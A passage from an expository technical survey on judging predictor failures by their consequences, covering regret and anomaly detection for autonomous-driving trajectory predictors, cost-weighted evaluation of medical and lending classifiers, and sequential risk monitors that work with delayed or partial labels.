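The theorem still holds, because it defines an anomaly differently from the labellers. Suppose the predictor gives a 20% chance that a car will cut in, and it does. The observed cost is then in the top 20% of predicted costs, but not necessarily in the top 5%. Under the theorem's definition this may not be an anomaly, but a person looking at the plot could well call it a dangerous misprediction. The best threshold in the test treated roughly the top 35% of costs as anomalous. A designer needs labelled data to find that figure, which weakens the claim that the method needs none.

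The small number of dangerous cases makes the rate noisy, since each miss changes it by about 1.1 percentage points. The same version's false alarm rate was only 4.2%, far below the 95% or more that its bound allowed, so the bounds are a poor guide to how often the detector errs in practice.

In the published examples of misses, the predictor was wrong but its forecasts were widely spread. A wide spread includes some dangerous futures, which raise the alarm threshold. In the false alarms, road users were close by and the forecasts were narrow. The detector therefore depends on the predicted spread being about right, which displacement error does not measure. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested how spread affects planning and found that planners reached their goal more often when the stated uncertainty matched the actual errors, though by somewhat longer routes.

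### Regret, computed in hindsight

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, replaced the comparison with predicted costs by a comparison with the best action the car could have taken. They call the difference regret. If h stands for what the other road users actually did, R is the planner's reward (higher is better here) and â is the action the car took, then

regret = max_a R(a, h) − R(â, h)

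Needless braking can have high regret even when it turns out no worse than the planner expected. In one example, a self-driving car drives inefficiently because it wrongly expects nearby cars to change lanes.

Rewards are hard to compare between situations, however. In one simulated scene, the car expects a stopped truck to move off, starts to change lanes and collides. In another, it swerves aggressively at a junction to avoid traffic. The regrets are 11.4 and 11.7, so the collision looks slightly less bad. Nakamura and colleagues therefore turn rewards into probabilities:

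P(a | h) = exp R(a, h) / Σ_b exp R(b, h)

where the sum runs over all candidate actions b. Their generalized regret is the probability of the best action minus the probability of the action taken. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

This puts the two scenes in the intuitive order, but for a questionable reason. If the ordinary regret is Δ, the formula makes the generalized regret equal to

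P(best action) × (1 − e^(−Δ))

When Δ is 11.4 or 11.7, the second factor is 0.99999, so the values 0.56 and 0.34 are almost exactly the probabilities of the best actions. They measure how clearly each best action stood out from the alternatives. With two equally good ways to avoid the truck, the car behind it would have had a regret of at most 0.5, even though the collision would have been just as bad.

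The probabilistic version's clearer advantage is that it also works for planners without a reward function, such as neural networks that generate likely paths. On a small wheeled robot, it gave a score of 0.31 when the robot mispredicted what a person would do and ran into them, but only 0.05 when a wrong prediction had no effect on the robot's route.

Both versions of regret hold the other road users' behaviour fixed when determining what the car should have done, but a driver might have behaved differently if the car had.

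### An alarm in every scene

Nakamura and colleagues compared these measures on 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. They selected the 20 worst by each measure:

- The scenes with the highest displacement error overlapped by only 35% with those that had the highest regret. Two random selections of 20 would overlap by about 21%. In one scene, most of the displacement error came from a faraway vehicle that the predictor kept expecting to change lanes.
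- The two versions of regret agreed on 95% of their scenes, so turning rewards into probabilities changed only one scene in 20.
- The detector of Farid and colleagues, which gives a yes or no instead of a ranking, flagged all 96.

Nakamura and colleagues suspect the last result comes from a change of setting. Their predictor was trained on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded human driving, and the simulated drivers behaved differently. With this mismatch, the predicted costs were far from the observed ones everywhere. Regret avoids this problem because it is calculated from what the other drivers did instead of what the predictor forecast.

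The number of checks may also have contributed, if a single alarm was enough to flag a scene. Farid and colleagues' bounds apply to one check at a time, whereas the guarantees for weighted averages hold for all steps together. Even if the predictions are exactly right, the observed cost exceeds all 59 samples in one check out of 60 on average. A scene with five other cars and two checks a second has 200 checks. If these were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be 97%.

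A detector that always raises an alarm is useless for picking out scenes, but it may still be correct, because the predictor may be unreliable everywhere, and an operator would want to know that. Regret cannot replace the alarm during a drive, since calculating it requires knowing what other road users did over the whole planned path. Nakamura and colleagues used it only on recorded runs and left run-time monitors to future work.

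### Retraining on the scenes with the most regret

They then used regret to choose training data. They held out 20 scenes for testing, three with high regret and 17 with low, and trained the predictor further on different selections from the remaining 76. The collision costs and regrets below are averages over three training runs.

| Extra training data | Collision cost, high-regret scenes | Regret, high-regret scenes | Collision cost, low-regret scenes |
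|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 | 0.41 |
| 20 scenes with lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 | 0.67 |
| 20 random scenes | 7.2 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 20 scenes with highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 | 0.40 |
| All 76 scenes | 1.2 | 0.013 | 0.49 |

Training on the 20 highest-regret scenes cut the collision cost in the high-regret test scenes by 65%. Training on random scenes cut it by 33%, so about half of the improvement came from simply having data from the new simulator. Choosing scenes by regret did not reduce regret itself any more than choosing them at random did, and there were only three test scenes. Training on all the data worked best in the dangerous scenes, which suggests choosing by regret only when using all the data is impractical.

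Displacement error reflects little of the benefit of training on high-regret data. On the high-regret scenes, the best predictor trained on that data had an average error only 9% lower than the best one trained on random data, but the group of predictors trained on high-regret data had about half the collision cost of the group trained on random data.

### What displacement error misses, and when it works

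Larger studies since 2025 have tested the link between prediction error and driving. They compare open-loop tests, which check a prediction or plan against a recording, with closed-loop tests, in which the system drives in a simulator and each action affects what it sees next.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran three learned predictors with the same planner on 9,059 scenarios. For all three, scenarios with lower displacement error tended to have slightly worse driving, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.40. This doesn't mean that more accurate prediction makes driving worse, because scenarios with low error can still be difficult to drive. In slow, dense traffic, for example, cars move too little to produce large errors.

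They propose a score that depends on the scene:

score = P_c × spread + (1 − P_c) × (−displacement error)

Here higher is better, and P_c is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. The score is based on the idea that a planner at a busy junction needs forecasts of every direction a car might take, while on a quiet motorway it needs an accurate path. The weight comes from what the car has already observed, so it is a legitimate state weight. The spread term is the problem because it does not depend on what happened next. A predictor can therefore raise its score in critical scenes by scattering its forecasts more widely, much as a heat forecaster could gain by exaggerating under a badly weighted score. The new score's correlation with driving performance had the right sign for all three predictors, but was only 0.18 to 0.27.

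Errors in a car's own planned path show the same mismatch. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studied models that plan a path directly from camera images. In one model, the plans from drives that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed drives. The two groups of drives passed through different situations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

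Their experiment is stronger evidence. They smoothed each planned path while keeping its endpoint fixed, which changed its average distance from the human path by about 3 centimetres. The closed-loop driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for one model and from 27.8 to 37.3 for another, even though the second model's plans moved slightly further from the human path. Before smoothing, 44% of the first model's planned positions required an acceleration or turn beyond the simulator's limits, and afterwards none did. Displacement error treats each position separately, so it barely changes when a path jerks from one point to the next.

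Another reason for the mismatch is that small errors lead a car into situations its training never covered. Yadav and Meisen let a model drive for two seconds at a time during training, then taught it to recover from wherever it ended up. This reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on the nuScenes dataset and 79.5% at the crowded junctions in the DeepScenario dataset. In these tests, the other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car.

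Displacement error can still be informative when the models being compared are similar. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a team at Waymo trained models of the same simple design with increasing amounts of computation. As computation grew, both displacement error and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation fell. The team argues that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives. Displacement error may therefore be adequate for tracking one family of models as it grows, but misleading for choosing between families. The link Waymo found also follows partly from its definition of failure, which included making much more or much less progress than the human driver, as well as causing a collision.

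### Scoring the plan by its consequences

For comparisons between different designs, newer open-loop tests check what a plan would lead to. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, examined one from the NAVSIM benchmark:

score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each component is higher for better driving. The first two multiply everything else, so a collision cannot be offset by a comfortable ride.

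They collected published results for systems that researchers had tested both on NAVSIM and in closed-loop simulation. Over eight systems, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. A strongly negative correlation for displacement error would mean that lower error predicts better driving. They report −0.36 over seven systems, but the figures in their table give −0.14. Neither of these correlations is distinguishable from chance with so few systems. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a similar contrast with a different simulator. A test based on simulated consequences correlated strongly with closed-loop results, while displacement error hardly correlated with them at all.

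A metric can correlate well with the driving score and still be poor at detecting danger. Among the components, progress had the highest correlation with the closed-loop score, 0.83, while avoiding collisions had only 0.45. This is partly because nearly all the systems already scored above 98% on collisions, and partly because the closed-loop test penalizes slow driving. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision record, came third on the NAVSIM score but fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. To find out which system is least likely to hit someone, an engineer would need to look at collisions separately.

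### Warnings that come in time

A better measure of failure helps little during a drive if the warning comes too late. The cost detector needs an observed cost, so it cannot react until another road user has started doing something unexpected. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that even after a car detects a failure, its planner may not have enough time to find a safe path.

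The driving model's internal activity might give an earlier warning. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, its predictions of where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. In a model trained to imitate human drivers, the signal for the vehicle it was about to hit became clear only in the last second before the collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. A model trained by trial and error in simulation showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to examine.

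More training data helped the models ignore distant vehicles. But they still gave nearby vehicles similar attention whether they were approaching or moving away, even though that difference determines whether a misprediction is harmful.

Jeon and colleagues also changed the models' internal predictions, and the planned path responded in 113 of 181 cases across three models. In only 34 of the 181 cases did they correct a mistaken prediction. In the rest, they made another vehicle appear to be on a collision course. They measured the responses in the plan that the classifiers read from the model, so the results don't establish how many real collisions a correction would prevent.

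Other recent monitors try to catch an unreliable predictor before its errors become dangerous. In *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025) combine a check for unfamiliar inputs with an estimate of the predictor's reliability over time, and use the result to intervene in planning. They tested this in three simulated scenarios. The approach might have worked better in the simulator where the cost detector flagged every scene, because it treats unreliability as a lasting condition instead of a series of separate alarms. But unfamiliar situations are not always dangerous, so the approach can bring back the alarms in harmless situations that the planning cost was meant to remove.

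Some newer driving models describe their intended manoeuvre in words before producing a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the two agree. If the description is to stop but the path continues, the monitor would flag the mismatch before the car follows the path. It would miss a wrong prediction that a pedestrian will wait if the description and the path both have the car continuing.

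## Monitoring classifiers whose misses cost more than false alarms

A collision alarm that stays silent before a crash does far more harm than one that sounds for nothing. The same imbalance exists in medicine and lending. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier, here a program that answers yes or no, to screen 10,000 people a year for a disease that 100 of them have. In the second year it flags fewer people:

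| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 180 | 100 |
| Error rate | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Cost, if a miss costs 50 false alarms | 1,180 | 3,100 |

The error rate improves, although the classifier now misses most of the people who are ill. The cost ratio, r, is the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. The second year has 40 more misses and 80 fewer false alarms than the first, so its errors do more harm, by the equivalent of 40r − 80 false alarms, whenever r is above 2.

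The error rate treats a miss as exactly as costly as a false alarm, a ratio of 1. A classifier that never flagged anyone would have an error rate of 1.0%, lower than in either year. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half the papers reported accuracy, which is 1 minus the error rate.

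Multiplying a probability score by an outcome weight rewards exaggeration, as the heat records showed, but weighting a yes/no classifier's mistakes is sound. A hospital that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm wants to flag even people at low risk. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the risk threshold for flagging. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, flagging someone with probability p of disease is worthwhile when the expected gain, p × r, exceeds the expected loss, 1 − p. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + r), or 2.0% when r is 50.

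### Net benefit when nobody agrees on a ratio

Doctors and patients often disagree about the ratio. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way around this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They calculate a classifier's net benefit at many ratios and plot the results as a curve. If n is the number of people screened, then

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × 1/r

Net benefit is measured in units of true positives. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to the profit of a wine importer who earns in one currency and spends in another, and so needs an exchange rate to calculate the profit. Here 1/r is the exchange rate that converts false positives into true positives.

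A decision curve also includes two strategies that need no classifier, flagging everyone and flagging no one. For the hospital, the net benefit per 10,000 people is:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | First year | Second year | Flag no one | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −100 | −60 | 0 | −9,800 |
| 2 | 33% | −10 | −10 | 0 | −4,850 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 62 | 30 | 0 | −890 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 76.4 | 38 | 0 | −98 |
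| 1,000 | 0.1% | 79.8 | 39.9 | 0 | 90.1 |

The second year's performance is not the best option at any ratio. Switching the classifier off is best below a ratio of 2.25, the first year's performance is best between 2.25 and 486, and flagging everyone is best above 486. Committee members who disagree about whether the ratio is 10 or 100 can therefore still agree that the classifier has got worse.

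When a model gives probabilities instead of yes or no, the ratio also determines whom it flags, so the counts change along the curve. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that helps doctors decide which men need a prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so considers missing a dangerous cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. At that threshold, using the model is equivalent to sparing about 40 men in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy without missing a dangerous cancer. The model is the best option at every plausible threshold above 2% or 3%, below which biopsying everyone is better.

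They also explain why the area under the curve, the measure used to compare the driving alarms, can't replace net benefit. If a fault divided every predicted risk by ten, the area would stay the same, because the patients' ranking by risk would not change. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy.

### The cost ratios inside the Brier score

The Brier score, which someone might use to avoid choosing a ratio, is itself an average over ratios. Let c be a false alarm's share of the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, so c = 1/(1 + r). Suppose the two costs are scaled to add up to 2, and the user flags everyone whose predicted probability q is above c.

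If the person is ill, the forecast leads to a miss whenever c is above q. The average cost over all values of c from 0 to 1 is

∫ from q to 1 of 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²

If the person is healthy, the forecast leads to a false alarm whenever c is below q, and the average cost is

∫ from 0 to q of 2c dc = q²

These are the two values of the one-outcome Brier score. In *Brier Curves* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri prove the result for a whole data set and plot the cost at each value of c, so that the area under the plot is the Brier score. (Flores and colleagues state the same result but leave out the factor of 2.) In one example, two decision trees for rating credit had the same Brier score on new data, 0.126. The plots showed that the predicted probabilities were reliable at one end of the range of costs but not at the other, which can't be seen from the Brier score alone.

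Choosing the Brier score therefore means choosing weights, and these weights are odd for a hospital. Half of the range covers situations in which a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only 9% covers situations in which a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 2% covers those in which it is more than 50 times as bad.

Other proper scores correspond to other weights on c. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) proves that one method of comparing forecasters includes all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. The logarithmic score weights each c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so cost ratios between 10 and 100 get the same total weight as those between 1 and 10.

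Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over ratios that no clinician would accept. Flores and colleagues answer by averaging over only the plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. For that range, the calculation raises every forecast below 5% to 5%, lowers every forecast above 20% to 20%, and then takes the Brier score. The result differs from the restricted average only by a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) uses Schervish's result to let clinicians spread the weight over the ratios they consider relevant.

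Restricting the range of thresholds can change which model scores better. Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 2% and the other half 50%. One model predicts 80% for the high-risk half, another predicts 12% for the low-risk half, and both are otherwise exact. In the half where each model errs, the ordinary excess is 0.09 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. If thresholds are limited to between 5% and 20%, the first model's excess falls to zero, because every doctor would biopsy the high-risk patients whether the predicted risk was 50% or 80%. The second model's excess is still 0.009, because doctors with thresholds below 12% would order needless biopsies.

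### An alarm on the running cost

Vickers and colleagues advise choosing the option with the highest net benefit even if its lead is not statistically significant. That makes sense for a single choice between options that are all available, but a monitor has to decide after every case whether to interrupt a working classifier, and an interruption has its own drawbacks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm for this situation. They call a model's expected loss its risk. The user picks any bounded loss, which can be 50 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and a tolerance ε for how much worse the risk may get. Before deployment, the monitor uses a labelled sample to compute an upper bound U on the original risk. During deployment, it computes a lower bound L_t on the average risk so far, using a confidence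 sequence, and sounds the alarm when

L_t > U + ε

If the average risk never rises by more than ε, a false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires the cases to be independent, but their distribution can keep changing.

This kind of monitor does not respond to changes that do not raise the loss. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then distorted the images and set the alarm for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only one distortion, shifting the digits, consistently raised the error rate that much, although it was arguably the mildest to the human eye. In another experiment, a classifier produced a set of possible labels that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. Of three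 levels of fog added to the photographs, only the thickest consistently set off the alarm.

An alarm does not prove that the model is at fault, since the loss also rises when cases become harder to predict. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem, using the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its monitor compares each new error with errors on earlier patients, after reweighting those patients to match the new mix of ages. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, who are well represented in the old data, the reweighting accounts for the change and no alarm is necessary. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would still set off the alarm. A second monitor that tracks only the patients' characteristics helps distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the disease.

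Averaging over the whole deployment also delays the alarm. If the hospital's classifier performed at its first-year level for 40,000 people and then deteriorated, raising the cost by 0.19 per person, the overall average would have risen by only 0.04 after another 10,000 people. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, or 20 steps if each test has an error probability of 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of this kind of monitor is shorter the more the loss has risen.

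*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a monitoring method that checks only a recent window of data at each scheduled review and raises an alarm only if the decision in use has become inadequate by more than a tolerance. The number of reviews must be fixed in advance so that the error probability can be divided among them. If each review has enough data, the alarm comes within about one window plus one review interval after a sufficiently harmful change.

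### Heavy weights need a bound that adapts to variance

In the hospital example, the average loss per person rises from 0.118 to 0.310. This rise is harder to detect than it looks because the loss for one person can now be as high as 50 instead of 1, and confidence bounds widen as the range of the loss grows. Dividing the loss by 50 to bring its range back to 1 leaves a rise of only 0.0038.

The simplest bound, Hoeffding's inequality, uses nothing but the range. With an error probability of 2.5%, its half-width after 10,000 cases is

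√(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014

This is more than three times the rise, even without the extra width that continuous monitoring requires. With a tolerance of zero, the hospital would have to screen about 500,000 people in each year before the alarm could sound, because both years need a bound.

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a wide interval because it allows for the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 for a loss between 0 and 1. The scaled cost in the second year has a variance of only about 0.006, because 9,840 of the 10,000 people have a cost of zero. With a variance-based bound for the first year and the stitched formula for the second, about 24,000 people in each year are enough. With 10,000 people, the half-width for the second year alone is still 0.0042, so the hospital's alarm would not sound in time.

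Weighting the errors adds no evidence, because a weight of 50 magnifies the rise in weighted error and its uncertainty range by the same factor. Almost all the evidence comes from the increase in misses from 20 to 60.

In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, variance-based bounds also detected harmful changes after fewer cases. The tightest bound in small samples assumes that the average loss stays constant after the change. If that average drifts, the user needs a different variance-based bound, which was at least as tight in larger samples.

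### Labels that arrive late

These monitors can score a decision only once someone knows the right answer. A customer may take weeks to report a fraudulent payment, and a loan may take years to default. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how such delays affect the monitoring of a mental health classifier. The monitor raised an alarm when precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, fell by more than 5%. It did so soon after the classifier began to deteriorate if labels were immediate. When labels arrived months or years late, as is realistic for mental health outcomes, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

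Monitoring the inputs while waiting for labels did not help there. The distributions of the most important inputs showed no detectable change, and the alerts that did occur were unrelated to the size of the problem. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this approach on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between the inputs and fraud. No method that uses only the inputs could detect that kind of change, and fraudsters have a reason to cause it.

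A guarantee can still hold when labels arrive late. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) checks randomly chosen cases and shows that its bound stays valid despite delays, as long as the choice of cases does not depend on the missing labels. The bound is wider while those labels are missing. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a monitor can process labels in the order they arrive if the errors are independent and the delays are unrelated to the outcomes.

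In lending, how soon a label arrives often depends on the outcome. If borrowers who default do so after about six months, while a two-year loan counts as repaid only at the end, the first labels to arrive are all defaults. A monitor that averages them would greatly overstate the default rate. The bank can avoid this by defining the label as default within a fixed period, such as 12 months, and scoring each prediction when the loan reaches that age.

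In diagnosis, the labels that never arrive tend to be the ones that would reveal misses, which are the more harmful errors. If the hospital gives a definitive test only to the people the classifier flags, it learns about every false alarm but may not hear of a miss until the patient returns with symptoms. In the second year it would see false alarms fall from 180 to 100 and might conclude that the classifier had improved. To estimate misses, it has to test a random sample of the people the classifier did not flag. If it tests one in ten, each miss it finds counts as ten in the estimate, which is noisier than a full count would be.

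### Monitoring with few labels or none

When only a small sample is labelled, another model can guess the missing labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates the loss from these guesses and uses the real labels to correct it. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 3% on both the unlabelled and the labelled cases, but the true rate on the labelled cases is 5%. The corrected estimate is then 5%. This estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, so the false-alarm guarantee does not depend on their quality, but good guesses make the estimate less noisy.

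They tested this with one real label for every 15 unlabelled cases at each step. On photographs that gradually became noisier, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor using only the real labels did so at about step 800, and a monitor using no labels never did. The permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, higher than most operators would accept. On a language model that answered questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one using only real labels at about step 530. The alarm came earlier when the model that guessed the labels was better, but the gain over using real labels alone was modest in both tests.

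The label-free monitor in the first test comes from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) and was designed for classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to new data without labels. It replaces the unknown loss with the classifier's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely label, and counts how often this exceeds a threshold. The classifier's probabilities need not be accurate, but high uncertainty has to go with high loss about as reliably as it did in the original data. The monitor can raise a false alarm if the classifier becomes uncertain about cases it still gets right, and can fail to raise one when it should if the classifier starts making errors without becoming more uncertain.

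That weakness matters most when misses do serious harm. With a threshold of 2%, every patient the hospital's classifier misses had a predicted risk of 2% or less. By this definition, the classifier's uncertainty about each of them was also 2% or less, so its most harmful errors are among the predictions that appear most certain.

### Which loans go wrong, and how many

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studies how to decide what to repair after an alarm in a model of mortgage prepayment, in which borrowers pay off a loan early and the lender loses future interest. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance. The model then predicts too few prepayments, although it may still correctly rank borrowers by how likely they are to prepay.

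Xu writes the true log-odds of prepayment as α + βθ, where θ is the log-odds the model predicts. The level, α, shifts all the odds together. The slope, β, measures how strongly prepayment follows the model's predictions. Suppose exactly one of two loans prepays in some month. The probability that it is the first loan is

e^(βθ₁) / (e^(βθ₁) + e^(βθ₂))

The level cancels out here, and it also cancels out with thousands of loans if the monitor conditions on the number of prepayments. The monitor can therefore test the slope without knowing the level. If the slope stays above a chosen limit, the probability that this test ever raises an alarm is at most 5%. A separate monitor tracks the level.

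Xu applied both to a sample of 1.3 million mortgages from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, comparing a model retrained every January with models left unchanged. Lenders often track the area under the curve monthly. For the retrained model, random variation with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the variance in this measure from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 to August 2025. The 95% intervals are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but much of the apparent change in the model's ability to rank borrowers may not be real.

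In the later period, the level monitor first raised an alarm in January 2018, for both the retrained model and a model frozen in 2015. The slope test never raised one for either model. Another of Xu's rules detects any change in the slope, even one within the tolerance. It computes an interval for the slope from every possible starting month and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all the intervals. It signalled a fall in the slope for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained model in August 2019. The rise is doubtful, because the average of the fitted slopes was slightly lower after the alarm than before. The rule guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average. In simulations with a constant slope, however, it raised a false alarm in just 2% to 7% of runs of about ten or twelve years.

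Ignoring the level makes detection slower. In a simulation where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, a restarted version of the slope test detected the fall in 99% of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A conventional monitor took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed substantially.

Decisions can be wrong even when the slope is correct. If the odds of disease doubled for everyone, the hospital's classifier would still rank patients correctly and the slope test would not raise an alarm. But a patient with a predicted risk of 1.5% would now have a true risk of about 3%, above the 2% threshold, and the hospital would send that patient home. Xu's level monitor could detect this shift, because doubling the odds changes α by 0.69, far beyond the monitor's tolerance of 0.10.
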